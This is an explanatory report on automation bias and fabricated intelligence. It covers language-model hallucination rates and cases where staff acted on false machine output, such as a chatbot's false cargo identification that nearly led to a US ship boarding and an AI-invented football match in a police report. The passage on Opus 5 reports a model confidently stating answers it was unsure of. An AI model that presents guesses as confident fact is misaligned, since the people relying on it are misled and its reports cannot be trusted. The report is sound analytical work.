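# Automation bias and fabricated intelligence: can human operators tell false data from real under time pressure?

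## What counts as fabricated intelligence and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It now concerns armed forces and security services too, because their staff increasingly act on reports, images and alerts that software has produced or summarised. Some of that material is false. False material counts as fabricated intelligence when it is a report, image, recording or data point that reaches its reader as evidence but is not based on anything real.

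An operator is anyone, such as an intelligence analyst, a ship's watch officer or a commander, who must act on, approve or pass on information from a machine. Operators' ability to tell false data from real matters most when they have only seconds or minutes to decide.

### How a report reaches a commander

The basic path from source to commander is old. A satellite, a radar, a listening station or an informant supplies raw material. Specialists turn it into something usable, for instance by translating an intercepted call or labelling the vehicles in a photograph. An analyst compares the result with other material, judges what it means and writes a report in a standard format. Watch officers and headquarters staff pass the report on or hold it back, and a commander decides what to do. At every handover, somebody has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

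Software is now used at each of these stages, often as a decision-support system, which gathers data and offers identifications, summaries or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two systems that work close to the sensor, the US Navy's AEGIS and the US Army's Patriot, which are air-defence systems that can label radar tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives two examples from further along, Ukraine's Delta, which pools battlefield sensor data for commanders to query, and the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help find targets. With Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. In the 2026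 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, where the same work once took hours or days. This faster process also leaves far fewer people who might stop and question an item.

Intelligence analysts also use chatbots. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account of an American analyst who used one to identify a ship's cargo. The identification was wrong, and the analyst also used the chatbot to put it into the format of an ordinary intelligence report.

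### Four sources of false information

A model summarizing ten intercepts for an analyst may invent an eleventh. An adversary or a hoaxer can plant a forgery, such as the letters purporting to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, which the International Atomic Energy Agency declared inauthentic in March 2003. A sensor or its software can misread a real object. That month and in the following weeks, Patriot batteries in Iraq twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Real data can also go out of date. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases that planners checked still listed its former address.

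Only the invention and the forgery are fabrications. The radar track that the Patriot software mislabelled came from a real aircraft, and the old embassy address had once been correct. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) likewise lists misidentified objects and invented information as separate mistakes that military AI makes. Checking for forgery will not reveal that software has mislabelled a radar return, because the return itself is genuine, and correcting an old address requires a newer database.

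A single report can contain both genuine and fabricated evidence, so each item has to be classified separately. Suppose a report correctly states that a brigade has moved to a certain town, but cites in support an intercept that does not exist. The intercept is fabricated intelligence even though the statement is true. This matters because a commander who believes that two independent sources confirm the move will commit more to it than one who knows there is only one source. Now suppose a genuine photograph of a burning fuel depot has a caption giving the wrong country and year. The photograph is still genuine, and an examination of its pixels would correctly show that, but the caption links it to the wrong event. If the captioner also made up a grid reference, that reference is a fabrication attached to a real picture.

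Invention is hardest to distinguish from misreading. If a model receives a real cargo manifest and reports machine parts that the manifest does not list, it may have misread an abbreviation or invented the parts. An operator who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which happened, and has to check the manifest in either case.

### How language models come to state falsehoods, and how often

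A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first set the model's internal numbers by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then adjust them so that its answers score well with human or automated graders. Recent models often draft and recheck their answers, and many can search the web or consult files. These steps catch errors, but the model still produces its answer token by token, and that basic procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true.

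A user might ask a model for the pennant number, the identifying code painted on the hull, of an obscure patrol boat. The training text contains thousands of pennant numbers, so the model has learned their format, but this boat's number may appear in it only once or not at all. The most likely continuation is then a correctly formatted number that belongs to another ship or to none. Because the format is right, a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one.

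Grading can make this worse. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If graders instead subtract a point for each wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so guessing is the better choice only when p is above one half.

The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models in this second way. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it answered only partially or not at all. In late 2026 two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4% each. Since the rate excludes the questions they got right, they gave wrong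 answers to at most about 4% of all questions. Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on it in late October.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But it gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. Anthropic reported the same trade-off for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. The model abstained less often than its predecessor and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

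All of this is a great improvement on November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results and the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. It is less clear that the tone of an answer has become a better warning to operators. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which its Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

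These numbers may not apply well to intelligence work. The test measures recall, whereas an analyst will often give a model a stack of documents and ask what is in them, and a model that rarely misremembers a fact may still add something the documents don't contain. Developers publish hallucination figures, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in its system card for GPT-6 Astra how it ran its evaluations. These figures also don't measure the base rate, the share of all incoming items that are fabricated, which depends on what operators ask, how hard the questions are and how many forgeries an adversary is sending.

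### Automation bias and its relatives

Writers on automation bias use two slightly different definitions. One is over-reliance on automation. The other, which Kahn and colleagues also quote in their 2026 study, is a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", and it concerns what the operator does, whether or not the machine is right. An officer who approves a hundred alerts without reading them shows automation bias in this second sense even if every alert is correct. The second definition is more useful here because it covers the habit before it causes harm.

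When harm does follow, it takes one of two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong machine output. In some of the Patriot incidents of 2003, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person's approval to fire, and a person approved the engagement of a track that the software had misidentified. An omission error is failing to act or notice because the machine gave no alert. For example, the "Drop-Track" function in AEGIS removes tracks from the operator's display when they fit preset criteria for false returns such as weather clutter. If it removed a real aircraft and the crew did nothing because the screen was empty, that would be an omission error. This case is hypothetical, and real omission errors are harder to find than commission errors, perhaps because something nobody noticed leaves less of a record.

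Complacency occurs before the decision, when an operator monitors a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues trace complacency in the Patriot units to causes that extended beyond the soldiers on duty: the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default, and training that critics described as rote drill.

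Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is correct or better than the alternative. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military one that was descending. In their 2026 study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output, but the 2024 brief they draw on says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew never took in the information, they did not distrust it, and training them to trust the system more would have helped only if they had rejected its output.

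Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how often it is right. A well-calibrated operator relies on the system heavily where it does well and lightly where it does badly, rather than moderately everywhere. The Navy tried to teach something like this in a 1991 training manual for AEGIS crews. The manual covers "identification friend or foe" equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The Navy warned that this equipment might be malfunctioning, so a missing reply did not prove that an aircraft was an enemy, and advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to the contact. Sending aircraft is also a form of independent verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that did not pass through the system that made it.

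### Authentic and true

An operator who asks "is this real?" may be making an authenticity judgement, about whether an item is a genuine record or was generated, or a veracity judgement, about whether what the item says is true. The operator can get either one right and the other wrong.

An operator who judges the miscaptioned photograph of the fuel depot to be genuine is correct, but is still deceived if they conclude that the depot burned last night in the country named in the caption. An operator who accepts the invented intercept about the brigade as genuine may still end up with a true belief about where the brigade is. An operator can also correctly identify a video of an attack as synthetic but wrongly infer that no attack took place, when the attack was real and a propagandist faked the video for lack of footage.

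The judgements also call for different checks. Provenance, the record of where an item came from and what was done to it on the way, mainly helps establish authenticity, while veracity needs independent verification. Intelligence staffs have long made a similar distinction. In the grading scheme common in NATO forces, a report carries a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. A paragraph from a chatbot fits that scheme poorly because its source is a mixture of whatever documents the model drew on and whatever it added, and no single letter describes both.

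Most experiments on fakes test only whether people can judge authenticity. Participants see faces or hear voices and say which are generated. Researchers measure how well participants tell real from generated separately from how readily they answer "fake". A good score on such a task is weak evidence that the same person would catch a false sentence in a genuine-looking report.

### Three questions in one

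Whether operators can tell false data from real under time pressure depends on at least three things: whether they can see the difference when they look for it, whether they look when the machine is usually right, and whether they have time to look. The Navy's 1991 manual shows how lack of time can override the other two. The Navy told crews not to trust a missing reply, but added that if time was short and no correct reply came, they must assume the contact was an enemy.

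Staff may lack the time to examine a fabricated item, have the time but not examine it, or examine it and fail to recognise it as false. These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fabricated items reach a headquarters. The staff have time to examine 80, actually examine half of those, and recognise 70% of what they examine, so they catch 28. Time pressure would probably lower that 70% as well, since people notice less when they hurry. If training made the staff perfect at recognising fabrications, they would catch 40, and the other 60 would still go through unexamined.

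## Cases in which false machine output was acted on

The public knows about such failures mostly from a few incidents, which differ a good deal. A British police force had more than a week to check a false sentence, and a missile crew in Kuwait had about a minute to check a false radar label. In one of the best-known cases, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew made mistakes even though their equipment was largely accurate. In another, the 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, the data was old rather than invented.

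### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

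Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

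It isn't clear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real manifest. CNN wrote that the chatbot misidentified the material, which fits a misreading, but one of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which sounds more like invention. Neither the manifest nor the chatbot's answer is public.

The analyst and the officials who received the report all believed the false statement, but they differed in what they knew about its source. The analyst knew that a machine had identified the cargo. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the analyst's conduct an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but it depends on whether the analyst looked for other evidence before passing the answer on, which nobody has reported. The officials seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved until they looked into it. They trusted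 a document that looked like the ones they normally trust. Warning them about chatbots would have done little good, since nothing in the report showed that one had been used.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain the uncertainty in their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. The second use of AI probably made that problem worse later in the process, because readers can't tell from a standard format how the analyst reached the conclusion.

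None of the accounts gives the time between the report and the planned boarding, but the military had time to draw up a plan, ready a boarding party and launch aircraft, which suggests hours at least. Someone could probably have asked early on where the cargo identification came from. Officials asked only just before the operation was due to start, and then called it off.

The most important gap in the story is why they asked. Keating points out that CNN's report does not explain how the error came to light. If a rule requires staff to re-examine the evidence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, although late, but if one officer happened to be uneasy, the US military avoided a confrontation with China by luck.

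The sourcing is thin, since CNN relied on four anonymous people, not all of whom vouched for every detail. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to an agency report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other news stories about the incident repeat CNN's and so add no independent support.

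Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded to the report by asking inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" and relies on press reports for its facts. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. The account of the near-boarding is plausible and specific, but unconfirmed.

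### A football match that never took place

The evidence about West Midlands Police is much better. In autumn 2025 the force was preparing for a match in Birmingham on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It advised the city's safety advisory group, a forum where the council, the emergency services and event organisers discuss public safety. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi no tickets for its supporters. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

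The written report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the Europa Conference League. The two clubs did not play each other. West Ham played Olympiacos of Greece that evening, in a different competition. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) quotes a member of the force who called it "an AI hallucination". Unlike the ship's cargo, this is a clear fabrication, since there was no match for the software to misread.

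The silver commander, the British police term for the officer in charge of the tactical plan, wrote the report, and the force's most senior level approved it. Neither caught the mistake, partly because some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit and the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation did not help prepare the report. Cooke concludes that the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. The chair of the advisory group had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

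The force had about eight days, which is short for a police bureaucracy, but looking up a football result takes less than a minute. Anyone who thought to check the sentence could have caught the fabrication without forensic skill or secret information.

The group first advised against away tickets on 16 October, eight days before it received the false sentence, so the invented match cannot have caused that advice. The false sentence could have influenced the second meeting, because the chair had said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". But one line about an old fixture seems unlikely to have decided the matter.

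The report's other errors probably did more damage. Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in it and connects only this one with AI. For example, the report claimed that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also claimed that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the only person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter.

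Cooke attributes the slant to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. A ban on Copilot would have prevented only one of the eight false statements. Confirmation bias may also have made staff less likely to catch the invented match, since people collecting support for a decision have little reason to check each item. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same report contained both kinds of error.

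Somebody leaked the report, and on 23 November *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. The force took longer to find out how the false match had got in. On 6 January 2026, more than ten weeks after the report, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, was still telling Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI to prepare it. He and a colleague had blamed a Google search. Sky Sports reported that Guildford then wrote to the committee's chair to correct the evidence and apologise, naming Copilot as the source of the "erroneous result".

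Inspectors examined about 200 documents, carried out 20 interviews and watched recordings of the meetings. Cooke's letter gave preliminary views, but the inspectorate's full report repeated the account of the Copilot search, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). By then the police watchdog was investigating Guildford, who had left the post, and three other officers and staff for gross misconduct. The link to Copilot is the weakest point because no log of the search has been published, so it depends on the interviewee and Guildford's letter. The interviewee and Guildford both had reason to know about the link and no obvious reason to invent it.

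### The bridge in Lancaster

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in the north of England, an AI-generated picture posted on social media showed Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. The bridge carries a main railway line. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains until staff could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to explain why such pictures matter to organisations that have to act on them.

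Unlike the invented football match, this picture was forged by someone who meant it to look real. The BBC reported at the time that Network Rail learned of it at about 12:30 a.m. and fully reopened the line at about 2 a.m. A BBC journalist put the picture through a chatbot, which pointed to places where someone might have altered it. Network Rail could send staff to check whether the bridge was standing, so it did not have to settle whether the photograph was genuine.

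Network Rail's controllers did not need to believe the picture to have good reason to stop the trains. Stopping is the better choice whenever the probability that the bridge is damaged, multiplied by the harm from a derailment, exceeds the harm from the delay. A derailment can kill dozens of people and a night-time delay does relatively little harm, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage could justify stopping. The earthquake was real, which made damage more likely than on an ordinary night.

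The controllers probably made a sensible decision on false evidence. The same reasoning makes the hoax effective, because a careful organisation will respond to an easily made fake even if it strongly doubts it. If a military headquarters sends a patrol to check each reported incursion, an adversary with an image generator could keep all its patrols occupied.

The public evidence on Lancaster is adequate to establish the delays and the inspection, but much weaker on what the controllers thought. Kamali and colleagues describe the incident in a few sentences as background to an experiment, and present it as a case of misclassification. The known facts don't establish that, since they fit equally well with a controller who suspected a hoax.

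### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The older cases don't involve generative AI, but investigators studied them in far more detail, and the people involved had very little time. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery tracked it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading towards them, so they fired at the aircraft and killed both airmen.

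The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry. They sent an identification query to the aircraft, received no reply, and took this as support for the software's label. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had most likely failed. A missile would not have replied either, so the crew could not tell from the lack of a reply whether they were facing a missile or an aircraft.

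The board found several causes outside the crew's control. The software used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited its view of what else was in the sky. With a better link to headquarters, the crew might have learned that a friendly aircraft was on its way home, which would have given them an independent check on the software's output.

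On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. By one account, interference between neighbouring radars had created a false missile track, and the interceptors then met the fighter by chance. If so, the track was fabricated data. The software may instead have misclassified a real object, the fighter, as it had in the Tornado case.

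A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Army's automatic procedures would have suited heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation can be fatal. In the 2003 war, however, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mislabelled just one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have produced about ten false missiles, roughly as many as there were real ones. A crew could not have seen that proportion from the label on a single track.

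Three people died because operators accepted the machine's output. The sourcing is strong, since two governments investigated. The errors were discovered only because of the shootdowns. The deaths on 23 March did not lead to changes in time to prevent the one on 2 April, though ten days is a short time to find the cause of a shootdown and change how every battery operates.

### USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, had correct data when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS system recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, acted on their reports.

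The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Some of the crew, having expected an attack, appear to have read the display as if one were under way.

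Kahn and colleagues contrast the shootdown with the Army's handling of Patriot, where they find a bias towards the system. The contrast is useful, but the crew were not simply choosing between their own judgement and the system's output. One sailor reported a military identification code, probably because the equipment was still set to receive signals from the airport, where Iran also kept fighters. The network had also given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. This may have contributed to the error, because anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

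The correct data was therefore on board, but it was mixed with misleading data and not always easy to find. One officer warned that the contact might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. The commanding officer of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which was not in the gunfight, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. This is only one comparison, and the two captains differed in other ways, but it suggests that the available information was good enough for a crew under less strain.

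American officials at first announced that the Navy had destroyed a fighter, but the mistake became known when the airliner failed to arrive. The ship's recorded data later contradicted what the crew remembered, and it provides unusually good evidence of what AEGIS displayed. The evidence of what each person noticed is weaker, because it comes from interviews with people who had just learned that they had helped to kill 290 civilians, and because the Navy was investigating itself.

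The Patriot and Vincennes cases together rule out the simplest remedy, a rule telling crews to doubt their equipment. Such a rule might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Vincennes crew one more reason to believe their own reports. Kahn and colleagues consider the Navy's efforts against automation bias fairly successful, but warn that mishaps are still possible when people are under stress.

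### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, in late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. Keating puts the dead at more than 150, most of them children. American targeting records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, which it had once been.

An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019 with a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. They used seven-year-old imagery, according to *The New York Times*.

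In the Minab strike, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a record that was once true had gone out of date, and nothing was fabricated. The strike is included here because commanders again acted on false information that their systems showed as current, but it is not evidence of how well people can spot fakes.

AI's part in the strike is uncertain. The Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and American forces struck about that many. Keating writes that questions remain about Maven's role in this strike. The senators who asked about the Chinese ship also want inspectors general to examine that role, and Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since modified the system. But a fully manual process using the same database would have found the same naval facility there. AI may have changed the pace. A thousand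 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and although staff can review many of them in the preceding weeks, such a long list leaves less attention for each.

Commanders could also have caught the mistake through target vetting, an optional process in American doctrine that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started it in this case. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the programme from which Maven grew, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

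All this comes from journalists' reports on an investigation, which cite mostly unnamed officials. The reports agree that old data was the likely cause. They are less reliable on why nobody corrected the database, and the officials involved also have the most to lose on that question.

### How the errors came to light

Evidence from elsewhere exposed the errors in these cases, and none of the people who had to act found them by looking more closely at the item in front of them. Officials went back to the intelligence behind the ship report, Network Rail sent people to the bridge, and a record of past fixtures showed that the football match had never been played. The Patriot crew did try to check, but they used a test that a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would fail.

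This suggests that these organisations did not mainly lack skill at recognising fakes, although that skill is useful. A fluent sentence about a match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv contains no flaw that a trained reader could spot. A radar label also looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

More time did not reliably help. The two air-defence crews had minutes or less, and in both cases the truth emerged only after people had died. But West Midlands Police had eight days, and the staff who maintained the target database had about seven years. In the near-boarding, officials probably had hours before anyone questioned the information. Time made a check possible, but someone still needed a reason to make one. Network Rail engineers had a reason because they inspect a bridge after a report of damage whether or not they believe the report.

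The people who could have questioned the output often did not know that a machine had produced it. The Patriot crew knew that software had labelled the track, but the safety advisory group in Birmingham received a police document, and the officials preparing to board the ship received an intelligence report. Both groups' mistake was to trust a colleague's work, and large organisations cannot function without such trust. Automation bias may explain why the first person accepted the machine's answer, but it explains less about why others later accepted it.

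These few cases cannot show how often people act on false machine output. Each is known because the error came out, usually through a death, a leak or a cancelled operation. False alarms that people quietly dismissed are harder to count, apart from famous exceptions such as the missile warning that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in 1983. In their letter, the senators ask investigators to look for further AI targeting failures that the government has not disclosed. Even a thorough search might miss some, because if the military boards a ship on a false report and never publishes what it found, outsiders have no way to discover the error.

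## Why people accept what a machine tells them

An intelligence analyst, a police force and a missile crew each accepted a wrong answer from a machine. Psychologists have proposed several overlapping explanations for this, and more than one can apply to the same person. But each predicts different mistakes, so a remedy that addresses one may do nothing about another.

### The proposed mechanisms

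The oldest explanation is that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut. People don't weigh all the evidence for every decision, so they rely on rules that usually work, such as trusting a doctor, buying a familiar brand or believing the computer. If this is right, people err mainly because they stop looking once they have an answer, and showing them the contrary evidence as prominently as the machine's answer should remove most of the errors.

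Another explanation is that operators with several tasks attend to whichever seems to need it most. If software reliably watches the gauges, they look at the gauges less and spend the time on something else. If so, errors should rise with workload and with each uneventful hour, and many should be omission errors. An operator with nothing else to do should make far fewer errors.

People may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. If operators treat software as a colleague in this way, those who feel personally answerable should check its output more, and adding a second person should help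 less than expected.

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a 2017 review, emphasised the effort of checking, or "verification complexity". An operator can confirm some outputs at a glance, but others require gathering several pieces of information, holding them in mind and working out what they imply together. If Lyell and Coiera are right, people will accept an output more often when it is harder to check, even if they trust it no more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that pattern. Effort can't be the only reason, though, since nobody at West Midlands Police made even the quick check that would have exposed the invented football match.

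### Students on a simulated flight

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a computer screen, which took most of their attention. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do.

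The eight flights lasted a little more than eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid missed six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

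They did this even though they did not think the aid was infallible. According to Skitka, they guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Their errors were more closely related to their feelings about responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had behaved.

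The aid still raised the total score. Students who had it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on routine events and lost about six on the twelve events where the aid failed.

In a follow-up experiment, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the people flying alone. This fits the idea of shared responsibility, but the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have distracted them. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Only a briefing on omission and commission errors helped, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but leaving omission errors unchanged.

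Skitka then asked whether people notice contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look for it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Across 18 variations, Skitka told them how often each source was right and asked which engine they would shut down. On average they did not favour the computer, and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. There was also no overall preference in a version about a car's oil warning.

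This supports the shortcut explanation, because the bias disappeared once people could see both pieces of evidence. But the students did not have to operate a joystick or work under time pressure, and nobody gives pilots the percentages in a real cockpit.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots, and not only students earning course credit, can act on an automated message that other evidence contradicts. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During a simulated flight, an automated message reported an engine fire while the other indications were normal. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire. Virtually all of them shut the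 engine down anyway.

The decision may have been defensible, for the same reason as Network Rail's decision to stop trains in Lancaster. An airliner can usually keep flying with one engine shut down, but an unchecked fire can destroy it.

Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots they studied described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. An operator who honestly reports having checked a warning against other evidence may therefore be wrong. After an incident, investigators need a recording of what was on the screen, as they had for the USS Vincennes.

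The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. Feeling responsible may cause people to check, or careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The analysis can't separate these explanations because the researchers made the comparison only after seeing the results.

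### Looking without taking in

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping forms of one problem, and that both come from how people distribute their attention. In their account, a reliable system, a heavy workload and a trusting operator together reduce attention to the raw data. Usually nothing bad happens, so the operator gives the data even less attention next time. If the operator notices a failure, attention recovers, at least for a while.

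An operator who is paying less attention may never look at the data, or may look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in, as a driver can look down a road and still pull out in front of a motorcycle. Manzey's research group observed the second failure in experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Some participants called up every reading they needed to expose a wrong diagnosis, and then accepted the diagnosis.

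A pilot who expected a high temperature and glanced at a normal gauge could plausibly have remembered a high reading, although such false memories can also form later. Skitka's scenario studies do not contradict this account, because Skitka tested whether the students had understood what both the computer and the gauges indicated before asking for a decision. This ruled out cases where a student looked at a gauge without taking in the reading.

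If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, a log showing that an analyst opened the source document is weak evidence that the analyst checked it. They also concluded that experts are susceptible and that simple practice does not fix the problem.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

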